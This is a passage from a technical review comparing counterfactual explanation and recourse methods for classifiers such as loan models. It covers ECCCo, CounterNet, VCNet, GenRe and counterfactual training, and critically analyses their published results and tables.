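Altmeyer and colleagues designed ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals) to prioritize faithfulness. They call a counterfactual faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for the desired class, and plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of that class.

A classifier doesn't store such a distribution, so they extract one from its scores. They define an input's energy as minus the model's raw score for the desired class, so inputs with high scores have low energy. They start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to lower their energy, adding a little noise each time. The resulting inputs serve as samples of the class as the model represents it. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real records in the class.

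ECCCo's search minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty

The first two terms are those of Wachter and colleagues. The energy term pulls the counterfactual towards what the model associates with the class. The last term penalises uncertainty through conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to work out which labels are plausible for an input, given the model's output. The penalty rises when several labels are plausible.

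Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets. The results below are for California Housing, with two groups of neural networks. The first group learned only to classify. The second consists of joint energy models, which also learn to generate realistic data. REVISE searches for counterfactuals with a separate generative model. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
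|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are about equally plausible for both groups of networks, so someone who saw only those couldn't tell that one group learned a far less realistic picture of the data. ECCCo's counterfactuals are nearly three times as implausible for the ordinary networks as for the other group. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations of the data.

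The evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as "if and only if". On handwritten digits, ECCCo's basic version produced less plausible counterfactuals than Wachter and colleagues' method, even for a convolutional network, a type suited to images. Only a variant that searched in fewer dimensions did better. The gains in faithfulness there were tiny, for example from 0.247 to 0.243 on a simpler network. ECCCo also has an advantage on the faithfulness measure because it minimises the same energy that is used to generate the comparison samples.

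Energy is also a questionable guide to what some models have learned. In the original bank example, the score rises with income without limit, so the energy keeps falling. By this measure, the ideal borrower has an infinite income, although the bank only fitted a line to separate good borrowers from bad ones. Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless they restrain the energy term. Their measure of faithfulness also needs gradients, so it can't be used on the random forests where Laugel and colleagues found most of their pockets.

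ECCCo and REVISE generally require applicants to make larger changes than Wachter and colleagues' method does. With the ordinary networks, ECCCo's larger changes don't lead to a more realistic target, so its output is better suited to people checking the model than to the applicants the model rejects.

### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the model, rather than the explanation method, should be responsible for making explanations plausible and actionable. An explainer can find a realistic counterfactual for a model that is easy to fool without making the model any safer. The findings of Gemou and Leemann and their colleagues are consistent with this argument, since changing the model changed the quality of the counterfactuals. Some training methods aim to remove such model quirks altogether. Problems can also start in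 the training data. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) added corrupted records to training data, which raised the cost of recourse in most of their tests.

In many cases, the explainer can still choose a justified counterfactual. The forest created the pocket, but it also approves the applicant if she repays 6, and records of past borrowers support that approval. An explainer that recommends the raise of 2 has picked the worse of two available counterfactuals. With the training records, it could have run the connection test and rejected the raise, even though it had no part in the training. If every counterfactual within reach were unjustified, no explainer could find a justified one, and the bank would have to change the model.

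A model's unreliable predictions in regions without training data do little harm as long as hardly anyone applies from there, but recourse can bring applicants into those regions. If the bank tells hundreds of refused applicants to raise their income to 42, it will soon be lending to people in the region where it knows least about who repays.

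## Does training the explainer together with the model help?

Guo and colleagues designed CounterNet to fix the misalignment they attribute to post-hoc methods. In the 2023 conference version, one neural network learns to make predictions and generate counterfactuals at the same time, so the explainer can adapt to the decision boundary as it forms. If their diagnosis is right, the same explainer should do worse when it is trained on a finished model. When they tested this, its counterfactuals required larger changes, but almost all of them were still valid.

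### How CounterNet works

The network consists of an encoder that compresses a person's data into a short list of numbers, a predictor that turns that list into a decision, and a generator that produces the counterfactual. In the Adult data, each record has 29 numbers after every category is given its own 0-or-1 entry. The encoder reduces these to 10, and the predictor computes another 10 before producing its decision. The generator uses both sets of 10 to produce 29 numbers describing an altered version of the person. Guo and colleagues expect the predictor's 10 numbers to contain information about the decision boundary.

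During training, the network also feeds each counterfactual back through the encoder and predictor to see what decision it gets. Write y for the true outcome (0 or 1), p(x) for the predicted probability of outcome 1, and x′ for the counterfactual. Each record then contributes three losses:

accuracy loss = (y − p(x))²

validity loss = (p(x) − (1 − p(x′)))²

proximity loss = (x − x′)²

The validity loss is zero when the two predictions add up to 1, for example 0.2 for the person and 0.8 for the counterfactual. Guo and colleagues weight the losses by 1, 0.2 and 0.1.

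Minimising the sum of the accuracy and validity losses works badly because the two conflict. Suppose the predictor gives 0.8 to a past borrower who repaid, so y = 1. The accuracy loss pushes her prediction, p, towards 1. But if her counterfactual is almost identical to her, it gets almost the same prediction, and the validity loss becomes (2p − 1)², which is smallest at p = 0.5 and so pushes her prediction down. At 0.8 the accuracy loss has a slope of −0.4 and the validity loss a slope of 2.4, or 0.48 after weighting by 0.2, so minimising the sum would make a correct prediction less certain. Guo and colleagues prove that the two losses conflict in this way whenever the prediction is right and the counterfactual is close to the person.

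Training could also reduce the validity loss by making the predictor steeper, so that a tiny change flips the decision. Recourse would then appear to take little effort, but the model would be more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When Guo and colleagues let the explanation losses change the predictor, it did become less stable under such attacks.

Their solution is to update the network twice for every batch of 128 records. The first update uses only the accuracy loss and adjusts the encoder and predictor. The second uses the validity and proximity losses and adjusts only the generator. The predictor therefore trains for accuracy alone, as an ordinary model would, and the generator learns from it.

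CounterNet therefore does not move the decision boundary to make recourse easier. Any benefit must come from its generator being better at finding counterfactuals for a boundary that ordinary training could have produced.

### The comparison with eight other methods

Guo and colleagues compared CounterNet with eight methods on Adult, Credit, HELOC (predicting who qualifies for a credit line secured on a home) and OULAD (predicting who drops out of an online course). These eight methods explained a network with the same encoder and predictor but no generator. Guo and colleagues class all eight as post-hoc, which is doubtful for the one from *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022).

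In the table, each cell gives validity first and then distance, which is the total absolute change divided by the number of inputs.

| Method | Adult | Credit | HELOC | OULAD | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterNet | 1.00 / 0.196 | 1.00 / 0.132 | 1.00 / 0.125 | 1.00 / 0.075 | 0.132 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.76 / 0.202 | 0.92 / 0.123 | 1.00 / 0.154 | 1.00 / 0.101 | 0.145 |
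| VCNet | 1.00 / 0.291 | 1.00 / 0.162 | 1.00 / 0.154 | 1.00 / 0.095 | 0.176 |
| C-CHVAE | 1.00 / 0.281 | 1.00 / 0.357 | 1.00 / 0.155 | 1.00 / 0.110 | 0.226 |

Each of the other five methods fell below 60% validity on at least one dataset. CounterNet's counterfactuals were the closest to the original inputs on every dataset except Credit, where Wachter and colleagues' search produced slightly closer ones but failed in 8% of cases.

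CounterNet lost almost no accuracy compared with the ordinary network. It scored 82.8% on Adult against the ordinary network's 83.1%, 81.9% against 81.3% on Credit, 71.6% against 71.7% on HELOC, and 92.9% against 93.4% on OULAD. One would expect this result because CounterNet's predictor is trained only for accuracy.

Wachter and colleagues' search was post-hoc on all four datasets but still succeeded every time on two of them, which suggests that something other than timing caused its failures. Six of Adult's eight features are categorical, compared with two of 23 in HELOC and eight of 31 in OULAD. Guo and colleagues let the search treat categories as continuous numbers, then rounded the result back to real categories. This rounding probably caused many of the failures on Adult.

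CounterNet is fast because it uses a generator, not because it trains the generator together with the predictor. It produces a counterfactual in less than a millisecond, while Wachter and colleagues' search takes more than a second. VAE-CF, a generator trained to explain a finished model, takes less than two milliseconds. Joint training also makes each pass through the training data take about three times as long as it does for the predictor alone.

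CounterNet did less well in the paper's appendix, where the results show that joint training doesn't guarantee validity or a short distance. On a small breast cancer dataset, a post-hoc search that favours confident predictions was valid every time at a distance of 0.023, while CounterNet's distance was 0.121, more than five times as far. On a forestry dataset with seven classes, CounterNet was always valid but moved twice as far as Wachter and colleagues' search, which was valid 92% of the time. CounterNet's accuracy there was also lower, at 88.7% against 91.1%. On images of the digits 1 and 7, where the task was to turn one into the other, only 52.4% of CounterNet's counterfactuals were valid.

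The appendix also lists CounterNet's distances as the shortest on Student Performance, a dataset about exam results. But the distances for six of the seven methods, including CounterNet, are identical to those for OULAD, so someone has probably copied the wrong column. In an earlier version of the paper, CounterNet's total distance on Student Performance was 20.1, compared with 13.2 for Wachter and colleagues' search, although the search found valid counterfactuals in only 80% of cases.

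### The same generator, trained afterwards

CounterNet differs from C-CHVAE and gradient search in many ways, so a more informative test keeps CounterNet's design and changes only the order of training. Guo and colleagues trained the predictor on the whole training set, froze it, and then trained the generator. In a third version, they trained CounterNet's predictor to imitate an already trained model and trained the generator at the same time.

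| Version | Validity | Adult | Credit | HELOC | OULAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor and generator trained together | 1.00 | 0.196 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Generator trained after the predictor | 0.99–1.00 | 0.276 | 0.247 | 0.153 | 0.099 |
| CounterNet fitted to a finished model | 0.98–0.99 | 0.217 | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.073 |

Training the generator after the model instead of together with it made the changes 41% larger on Adult, 87% on Credit, 22% on HELOC and 32% on OULAD. On Adult, the difference totals 2.3 across the 29 inputs. Switching one category for another, such as one occupation for another, changes two inputs by 1 each, so the difference is slightly more than one additional switch.

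This is the paper's best evidence for joint training, and it concerns cost. It does not support the claim that post-hoc explanations fail because they are generated without information about the model's training. The generator trained after the model produced valid counterfactuals in at least 99% of cases, so joint training had almost no invalidity to remove. The low validity of some rival methods must have other causes.

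Training the predictor and generator together can also reduce validity. Guo and colleagues tested two other variants of joint training, and both produced valid counterfactuals less often than the post-hoc generator on all four datasets. On Adult, validity fell to 64% when they combined all three losses in a single update. It was 86% when they replaced the squared errors for accuracy and validity with cross-entropy, another standard measure of prediction error.

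The third row of the table does not fit the misalignment theory well. That version is post-hoc by the usual definition, because it explains a model that had already finished training, yet its counterfactuals required less change than those of the generator trained afterwards on three of the four datasets. Its average distance was 0.147, against 0.194 for the later generator and 0.132 for the original CounterNet. This removed about three quarters of the extra distance, although the model being explained took no part in the joint training. The generator seems to benefit from training with a network that is still learning, even if that network is a copy rather than the model being explained.

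The paper doesn't specify whether these counterfactuals were tested for validity on the finished model or on its imitation. If the imitation was used, some of them may fail on the finished model.

### What else could explain the difference in cost?

The post-hoc generator may have recommended larger changes than necessary. Suppose a generator tells the loan applicant to repay 9 when 6 is enough. The advice is valid, but a heavier weight on proximity might reduce the repayment without making the advice fail. A generator with nearly perfect validity and long distances is the obvious candidate for this adjustment. Guo and colleagues list one set of weights for CounterNet and report no separate search for the post-hoc version. A fairer test would vary the proximity weight for both and compare the shortest distance each could reach at the same validity.

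Differences between two versions of CounterNet, both of which trained the explainer and predictor together, suggest that settings matter about as much as when the explainer is trained. The earlier version's average distance was 7.173 on Adult (0.247 per input) and 11.923 on OULAD (0.094 per input). The 2023 distances on these datasets are about 20% lower, while those for Wachter and colleagues' search and C-CHVAE are the same in both versions. Between the two, Guo and colleagues raised the weight on proximity from 0.01 to 0.1 and stopped the second update from changing the encoder and predictor. The post-hoc generator's changes would have been only 12% larger than the earlier CounterNet's on Adult and 5% larger on OULAD. On HELOC, CounterNet's distance did not change between versions, so the gap would still have been 22%.

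A fully trained predictor may also give the generator a weak training signal. The generator learns from how the prediction responds to small changes in the counterfactual, and a very confident network's prediction hardly changes. For a standard output unit, the response is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A network is less confident early in its training, so a generator trained alongside it gets a stronger signal. This would explain why training the generator on an imitation helped. If so, a bank could save copies of its model during training and get the same benefit afterward by training a new generator on them in order, though Guo and colleagues did not try this.

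Chance may have contributed too. The two versions came from separate training runs, so their predictors may have slightly different boundaries and therefore different lowest possible costs. The paper reports one figure per dataset, with no measure of variation between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 87%, but it is harder to rule out for a gap of 22%.

The experiment also didn't test the simplest remedy, which is to search for a smaller change after the generator answers. Both generators write their answer in one pass without checking it. When the advice is valid, a bank could query its model at smaller repayments and recommend the smallest one that still gets the loan approved. If both generators' advice then asked for equally small repayments, joint training would save a little computing time but wouldn't help the applicant. The experiment shows that joint training helped this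 generator find closer counterfactuals with these settings, but not that a post-hoc method couldn't find them.

### Ignoring the small changes

Some counterfactuals include changes too small for anyone to carry out. Guo and colleagues give the example of a person whose daily sugar intake should go from 700 grams to 700.523. In the earlier version of their paper, they tested what happens when people ignore such details. They reversed every change of 2 units or less in a numerical feature and asked the model again. On most of the six datasets validity barely moved for most methods, but on Breast Cancer it collapsed for several of them:

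| Method | Valid with all changes | Valid without small changes |
|---|---|---|
| CounterNet | 100% | 93.7% |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 100% | 69.9% |
| C-CHVAE | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| ProtoCF, a search guided by typical examples | 100% | 32.9% |
| VAE-CF | 38.5% | 21.0% |
| DiCE | 99.3% | 19.6% |

Part of the reason is that ProtoCF and DiCE made smaller changes. Their total distances were 2.1 and 2.3, compared with 4.0 for CounterNet, so they had less margin when some of the changes were removed. This can't be the full explanation, because Wachter and colleagues' search made changes as large as CounterNet's and still lost 30 points.

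The test is also harsher than it sounds. All the methods had changed nearly all 30 measurements, and the rule reversed at least 20 of these changes on average. Because the threshold is 2 units for every feature, the rule reverses every change to a measurement that varies by less than 2 across all patients, even if the change is large for that measurement. A threshold that accounted for each feature's range would be closer to what people ignore in practice.

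CounterNet's good result may therefore reflect a few large changes that remain after the small ones are removed. Guo and colleagues did not run this test on the post-hoc version of the generator, so it is unknown whether joint training produced those large changes. The figures reprinted in the 2023 paper come from the earlier training procedure. On Adult, the reprinted distance after removing small changes is larger than the new CounterNet's distance before removing any.

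An example from the same work shows that valid advice may not make sense. For one person in the Adult data, CounterNet changed age, education and working hours. The system then drops the small change in age and advises the person to go from a high-school diploma to a doctorate and cut the working week from 48 hours to 33.5. The model would then predict an income above $50,000. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues held features such as gender fixed, which left validity unchanged and altered the distance by less than 0.01, but this restriction would still allow the system to recommend a doctorate.

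### VCNet is jointly trained as well

Guyomard and colleagues describe VCNet as a model whose predictor and counterfactual generator are trained together, and they name CounterNet as their inspiration. It is therefore odd that the 2023 comparison lists VCNet among the post-hoc methods.

VCNet's training uses no counterfactuals, so it does not directly optimize them to be valid or close to the original. Its generator is an autoencoder, which compresses a record into a short code and then rebuilds the record from it. The part that rebuilds the record also receives the predictor's class probabilities, so the code does not need to store the class and can represent everything else about the person. To explain a refusal, VCNet keeps the applicant's code, replaces "refuse" with "approve", and rebuilds the record. The result should be a similar person of the other class, but both its validity and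 its closeness to the original depend on the code and the class staying separate.

The predictor and the autoencoder share their first layers, and each update trains both. Training the explainer can therefore affect the predictor, unlike in CounterNet (2023). Accuracy was only 0 to 2 percentage points lower than CounterNet's.

Guyomard and colleagues also built a post-hoc version, in which the autoencoder learns from the outputs of a finished predictor. Here validity did fall sharply:

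| Dataset | Validity, trained together | Validity, post-hoc | Passes through the data, together | Passes through the data, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.00 | 0.84 | 250 | 10 |
| HELOC | 1.00 | 0.77 | 200 | 100 |
| OULAD | 1.00 | 0.74 | 40 | 40 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 100 | 30 |
| Student Performance | 0.96 | 0.46 | 50 | 50 |
| Titanic | 0.92 | 0.38 | 100 | 20 |

They conclude that joint training aligns the explanations better with the predictions. However, the post-hoc autoencoder had much less training on four of the datasets. On Adult, it made 10 passes through the data instead of 250. Shorter training can't explain the whole difference, because validity also dropped on OULAD and Student Performance, where the number of passes was the same.

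CounterNet's post-hoc generator was trained with a validity loss, so every failed counterfactual pushed it towards the other side of the boundary, and it reached 99% validity or more. VCNet's post-hoc generator had no such loss and had only learned to rebuild records. The two generators have different designs, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a generator for a finished model can be reliably valid if its training penalises failure, and that joint training matters more without that penalty.

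The VCNet experiment provides little evidence on whether joint training leads to smaller changes. The post-hoc version made slightly smaller changes on three datasets and much larger ones on Breast Cancer. Its reported distance on Adult, 17.28, is larger than the data allow, because two numerical features scaled to between 0 and 1 and six categorical features can differ by at most 14.

It is unclear which version of VCNet Guo and colleagues ran. They write that every method they compared with CounterNet explained an already trained model. But their VCNet always produced valid counterfactuals on Adult, HELOC and OULAD, and in Guyomard and colleagues' tests only the jointly trained version did so on those datasets. If Guo and colleagues used the joint version, CounterNet's smaller changes to the input reflect a difference between two jointly trained designs and don't show whether joint training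 helps. VCNet's larger changes may also make its counterfactuals more plausible, since they were closer to real records than CounterNet's on three of the four datasets.

### GenRe, a generator for a finished model

*From Search to Sampling* (Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi, 2025) presents GenRe, a post-hoc generator whose training starts after the classifier is finished. The paper describes GenRe's objectives as trained "jointly", meaning that one generator learns to balance validity, cost and plausibility. GenRe's performance can also help show whether a generator and classifier need to be trained together.

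Its main difficulty is that no dataset pairs refused applicants with good advice. Garg and colleagues make such pairs from ordinary records. They match each refused person with someone who had the good outcome and whom the classifier also approves with confidence, chosen at random with probability proportional to e^(−5 × cost). For example, if the loan applicant could be paired with either a borrower with an income of 41 and a debt of 5 (cost 0.75) or one with an income of 52 and a debt of 9 (cost 0.90), she would get the first about 68% of the time and the second about 32%. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns from many such pairs to generate a suitable target one feature at a time. When someone asks for recourse, it generates ten targets and returns the one that the classifier scores highest.

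The evaluation was stricter than a normal validity check. Garg and colleagues used a random forest as the real decision-maker and counted recourse as successful if the forest approved it. None of the methods had access to the forest, only to a neural network trained on its decisions, with an accuracy between 70% and 77%. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the total distance.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | HELOC |
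|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 51% / 0.31 | 59% / 0.20 | 35% / 0.79 |
| CRUDS, a search within a generative model | 100% / 3.17 | 98% / 1.10 | 100% / 4.30 |
| Nearest suitable record | 85% / 0.47 | 99% / 0.45 | 96% / 1.57 |
| GenRe | 100% / 0.69 | 99% / 0.51 | 100% / 2.01 |

Wachter and colleagues' search did much worse here than in other tests, but it was designed to cross the network's decision boundary, which differs from the forest's. GenRe was trained on data from people who had in fact succeeded, and it did well when tested on the forest, even though neither GenRe nor its classifier had access to it. A generator can therefore give almost perfectly valid advice without being involved in the model's training.

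Much of GenRe's performance comes from the choice of records. The third method in the table has no generator and returns the nearest person who meets the two conditions that GenRe uses for its pairs. On COMPAS, it was as successful as GenRe and required 12% less change. On HELOC, it required 22% less change but failed in 4% of cases, while GenRe had no failures. The generator made a large difference to success only on Adult.

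The GenRe results don't show how joint training affects the size of the changes people must make, because Garg and colleagues did not include CounterNet in their comparison. The distances reported in the two papers aren't comparable either, because the two teams prepared the data differently and measured success against different models. A direct test would train GenRe, CounterNet and a well-tuned post-hoc version of CounterNet's generator on the same records, then compare the size of the changes each recommends for the same people.

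### Has anyone else confirmed the result?

The VCNet paper has the closest thing to an outside check of CounterNet. Guyomard and colleagues recomputed the counterfactuals using CounterNet networks already trained by its developers. Validity was at least 99% on all six datasets. The distances on Adult, HELOC and OULAD were within 1% of those in the earlier version of CounterNet, but the distance on Breast Cancer was 1.51, compared with 3.98 in that version. This confirms that the published networks behave largely as described. It doesn't test whether someone who trained CounterNet from scratch would get the same results, and it predates the 2023 version, which has lower distances.

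Recourse Bench doesn't show whether joint training helps, because its 27 methods don't include CounterNet. Ahmed and colleagues give each method read-only access to the model it explains, so that it can't alter the model by accident. That design doesn't accommodate methods that train their own predictor, as CounterNet does.

ReLax, a benchmarking library whose documentation lists nine methods, includes CounterNet. But two of CounterNet's developers also worked on *ReLax* (Guo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), so a result from it would not be independent. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ReLax does not systematically check whether its versions of the methods reproduce the published results. So far, only one team seems to have run the most important experiment, training the same generator before and after the predictor is finished.

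### When joint training is not an option

Joint training requires control over how the model is built. A consumer group trying to explain a bank's refusals doesn't have that control, and neither does a lender that buys its credit scores from another firm. A bank may also not want to replace a model already in use just to get better explanations. CounterNet's generator learns from gradients passed through the predictor, so a bank that uses a random forest would have to switch to a neural network or use a differentiable approximation of the forest.

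A lender with a proprietary model can use the kind of imitation that Guo and colleagues tested if it can query the real model to check the results. Garg and colleagues assume even less access. The decision-maker's model is secret, and only examples of past decisions are available. Nobody can check the advice in advance in that case, so the applicant finds out whether it works by applying again.

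## Can a model be trained so that its counterfactuals are cheaper and more realistic?

CounterNet leaves the decision boundary where ordinary training puts it. Other researchers change the boundary itself, and any explainer can then be used to find counterfactuals. In the loan example, these researchers would favour the alternative model that approves the applicant after a repayment of 4 over the original, which requires 6.

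### Putting approval within reach

Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, proposed a training objective that favours the gentler model. The lender first decides which features applicants can change, in which direction and by how much. Training then minimises, on average over the records,

loss(g(x), y) + λ × minimum of loss(g(x + δ), 1) over all permitted changes δ

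where g(x) is the predicted probability of the favourable outcome and y is the true outcome, 0 or 1. The first loss is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The recourse term after it is small if some permitted change would take the person to a confident approval.

Suppose the bank permits repayments of up to 4. The applicant's best permitted score is then −0.2 under the original model and 0 under the alternative. The standard logistic formula converts these scores to probabilities of 45% and 50%, which give recourse terms of 0.80 and 0.69. Both models give her present file the same score, so the choice between them depends only on the recourse term.

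The formula reverses adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples. Adversarial training searches for the small change to an input that most damages the model's prediction, and penalises the model if the prediction changes. Ross and colleagues instead search for the change that most helps the person, and penalise the model if the prediction does not become favourable. To keep this fast, they approximate the model as linear around each record.

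To get the guarantee, the lender then lowers the approval threshold. It applies the recommended change to each record it kept out of training, and sets the threshold so that nearly all of the changed records pass. With Ross and colleagues' settings, the lender can be 95% confident that at least 95% of new applicants will have recourse.

This holds only if new applicants come from the same population as the records and the lender keeps the same model and threshold. The definition also counts anyone the model approves outright as having recourse, so a lender could satisfy it by approving everyone, as Ross and colleagues point out.

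They tested the training on four datasets, allowing one or two features to change by at most 0.75 standard deviations. For the first comparison, they set the threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of favourable predictions that are correct with the share of deserving people who receive a favourable prediction.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, recourse training | Refused people with recourse, ordinary | Refused people with recourse, recourse training |
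|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21% | 50% |
| COMPAS | 66.7% | 56.5% | 58% | 100% |
| Bail (reoffending) | 64.3% | 62.9% | 32% | 100% |
| German Credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80% | 86% |

Ross and colleagues say the loss of accuracy is not noticeable, which is hard to accept for COMPAS. The precision and recall they publish imply that the ordinary COMPAS model gave a favourable prediction to about 72% of people and the new one to about 98%. Predicting a favourable outcome for everyone would have been right about 55.5% of the time, only a point less than the new model. The perfect recourse rate therefore describes the 2% or so of people whom the model still refused. The Adult results are better evidence because both models approved about a third of people. The rise in the recourse rate from 21% to 50% is therefore a real gain, though accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

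The results with the guarantee in force need the same caution. At least 97% of people on every dataset then had recourse or were approved outright, but lowering the threshold achieved this for the ordinary models too. The F1 scores show what the special training added. The last column below is calculated from the share of favourable outcomes implied by the other published figures.

| Dataset | Ordinary training with guarantee | Recourse training with guarantee | Approving everyone |
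|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.40 |
| COMPAS | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.71 |
| Bail | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.78 |
| German Credit | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.43 |

Only on Adult does the training clearly beat a lender that says yes to everybody.

The guarantee also depends on a sensible list of permitted changes. For the Adult dataset, Ross and colleagues give an example that advises a person to get 1.4 more years of education and work 3 more hours a week. For the COMPAS dataset, they let people change only the number of prior crimes, and their example advises reducing it from 2 to 0.667. They argue that such features can count as changeable if the person can wait and apply again, but waiting doesn't reduce the number of past crimes.

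Classifiers trained to tell the recommended files from real ones were right 47% to 56% of the time, close to guessing. This is some evidence that the recommended files are realistic, but small changes to one or two features would be hard to spot even if they weren't.

### Trees and forests

Ross and colleagues' method needs gradients, so it can't train the tree models that many lenders use. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that can in *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse*. In their example, an applicant with two existing loans wants to buy a car. One tree approves him if he pays off a loan. Another requires a different loan purpose or more education, so he has no practical way to qualify while the lender uses that tree.

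The algorithm grows a decision tree one split at a time, as usual, but scores each split by its errors plus a penalty for each person who can't reach an approving leaf within a cost budget. It can then switch some leaves from "refuse" to "approve", choosing ones that add few errors, until few enough people are left without an approving leaf they can reach. A forest combines many trees grown with the same splitting rule.

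Kanamori and colleagues measure cost as the largest shift in a person's percentile rank on any feature. With forests of 200 trees, their training method lowered the average cost of advice that worked from 0.447 to 0.283 (about 45 to 28 percentile points) on FICO, a credit dataset, and from 0.293 to 0.166 on Credit. Accuracy stayed comparable on almost all of the four datasets. Plausibility hardly changed, so the advice required smaller changes but was not more realistic. The advice also succeeded more often when the test included knock-on effects between features, based on causal links estimated from the data. On FICO, this success rate rose from 32% to 65%.

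These estimates of the required change come from feature tweaking, the heuristic that Parmentier and Vidal found could return changes many times larger than necessary, so they may overstate what either kind of forest requires. The comparison also happens to show that a perfect recourse rate can be misleading. On Credit, a forest that Kanamori and colleagues restricted to changeable features achieved one by approving everyone.

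### Counterfactual training, step by step

Altmeyer and colleagues aimed at realism as well as cost in *Counterfactual Training*, the 2026 method that feeds a model's own counterfactuals back into its training. Each pass through the data goes as follows:

1. The program draws a sample of training records, 5,000 per pass for the real datasets. It picks a new class for each at random, along with a real record from that class.
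2. It runs a gradient search on the model in its current state, usually with ECCCo, the method designed for faithfulness. A counterfactual is finished when the model gives the new class a set probability, which was 50% for most datasets.
3. It pairs each finished counterfactual with the real record and keeps some unfinished ones as adversarial examples.
4. It updates the model to reduce the total of four terms:

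prediction loss + λ₁ × (energy of real record − energy of counterfactual) + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × size of the energies

As in ECCCo, a high score for the class means low energy, so reducing the λ₁ term raises the real record's score and lowers the counterfactual's. If a search ended at an income of 300 and a debt of 110, the update lowers that profile's score, and later searches have to end at profiles more like those of people who repaid. Once the counterfactuals resemble real records, the two adjustments cancel out. The last term squares the energies to stop them growing without limit.

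The adversarial examples take almost no extra computation, because the search from refusal to approval already passes through files that differ only slightly from the original. The program keeps the last file in which no feature has changed by more than a small limit, gives it the original label, and penalises the model for misclassifying it.

Features that people can't change need separate treatment. Suppose the bank also uses age, the applicant is 30, and the real record belongs to a borrower of 45. In a linear model, the λ₁ term changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two files, so this pair would increase the weight on age and make the model favour older people. To prevent that, the program sets the borrower's age to 30 for the comparison, which makes the age difference zero, so the model has to learn from income and debt instead. Altmeyer and colleagues prove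 that this makes a linear model relatively less sensitive to the protected feature, provided that the features vary independently within each class and each follows a bell curve of the same width in every class. Real data rarely meet these conditions. They also warn that an unprotected feature can stand in for a protected one, as years in a job might for age.

### What counterfactual training achieved

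Altmeyer and colleagues compared networks with a single hidden layer of 32 units, trained with and without the method. They used four artificial datasets, four real tables and a set of handwritten digits. Their headline figure, a fall in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles and from a measure that compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real data as a group. Average distance from real records fell by 59% on the same circles. The gains on the real tables were smaller:

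| Dataset | Implausibility, average distance | Implausibility, group comparison | Cost, age protected | Cost, all features free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | −34% | −4% | +5% |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | +33% |
| Credit Card Default | −10% | −50% | +18% | −27% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | +22% |

The changes for the Adult dataset in average distance and in both kinds of cost are too small to distinguish from chance. With protected features, cost fell by 18.5% on average (rounded to 19% in the paper's summary), but individual results ranged from a 66% fall to a 35% rise. With all features free, cost rose by about 2% on average. The two cost columns are not fully comparable because the searches with age protected stopped at a 50% probability of the desired class, while the default for the others was 95%.

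Protecting age doesn't explain the reductions in recourse cost well. On Give Me Some Credit, where cost fell most, the trained network became more sensitive to age, from 0.16 to 0.71 on a standardised scale. On Credit Card Default, its sensitivity to age fell to zero, yet recourse cost rose. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that making counterfactuals more plausible raised the cost on Credit Card Default by more than protecting age lowered it. For Give Me Some Credit, they suspect that the data violate their assumptions, that other parts of the training objective interfere, or that their sensitivity measure is poorly suited to this dataset.

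Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, except for a substantial drop on Give Me Some Credit. The new networks were much more resistant to attack. Under the larger perturbations, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while the new networks lost far less. Each part of the objective helped on its own, although the λ₁ term produced most of the improvement in plausibility.

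Altmeyer and colleagues got similar improvements when they trained a model in the ordinary way for the first half of training and used their method only for the second half, so a bank might be able to adapt a model it already has. The adapted model would still replace the old one, and some decisions would change.

### Lower success rates, and the authors' explanation

Counterfactual training made the same search succeed less often. Within the limit of 50 steps, the share of counterfactuals that reached the desired class fell from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on Credit Card Default. Protecting age made little difference to these rates.

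Altmeyer and colleagues reply that more or larger steps would restore success. This is plausible, because a network that resists small changes has gentler slopes, so a search of fixed length covers less ground. A bank could easily run more than 50 steps. But they give no success rates for longer searches, and the reported rates alone can't show whether a search was still progressing or stuck at a local minimum, where extra steps don't help. An exact solver could distinguish these cases and show whether the minimum cost had really fallen. A network with 32 hidden units is only slightly larger than the networks of about 20 neurons that Mohammadi and colleagues solved.

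They also argue that people care about how far they have to go rather than the number of search steps, and that distances fell on most datasets. Distances fell on seven of the nine datasets when some features were protected, but on only four when all were free. The averages also leave out failed searches. On an artificial dataset with overlapping classes, the average distance with a protected feature fell by 41% while the success rate fell from 56% to 34%, so the average may have fallen because the hardest cases dropped out.

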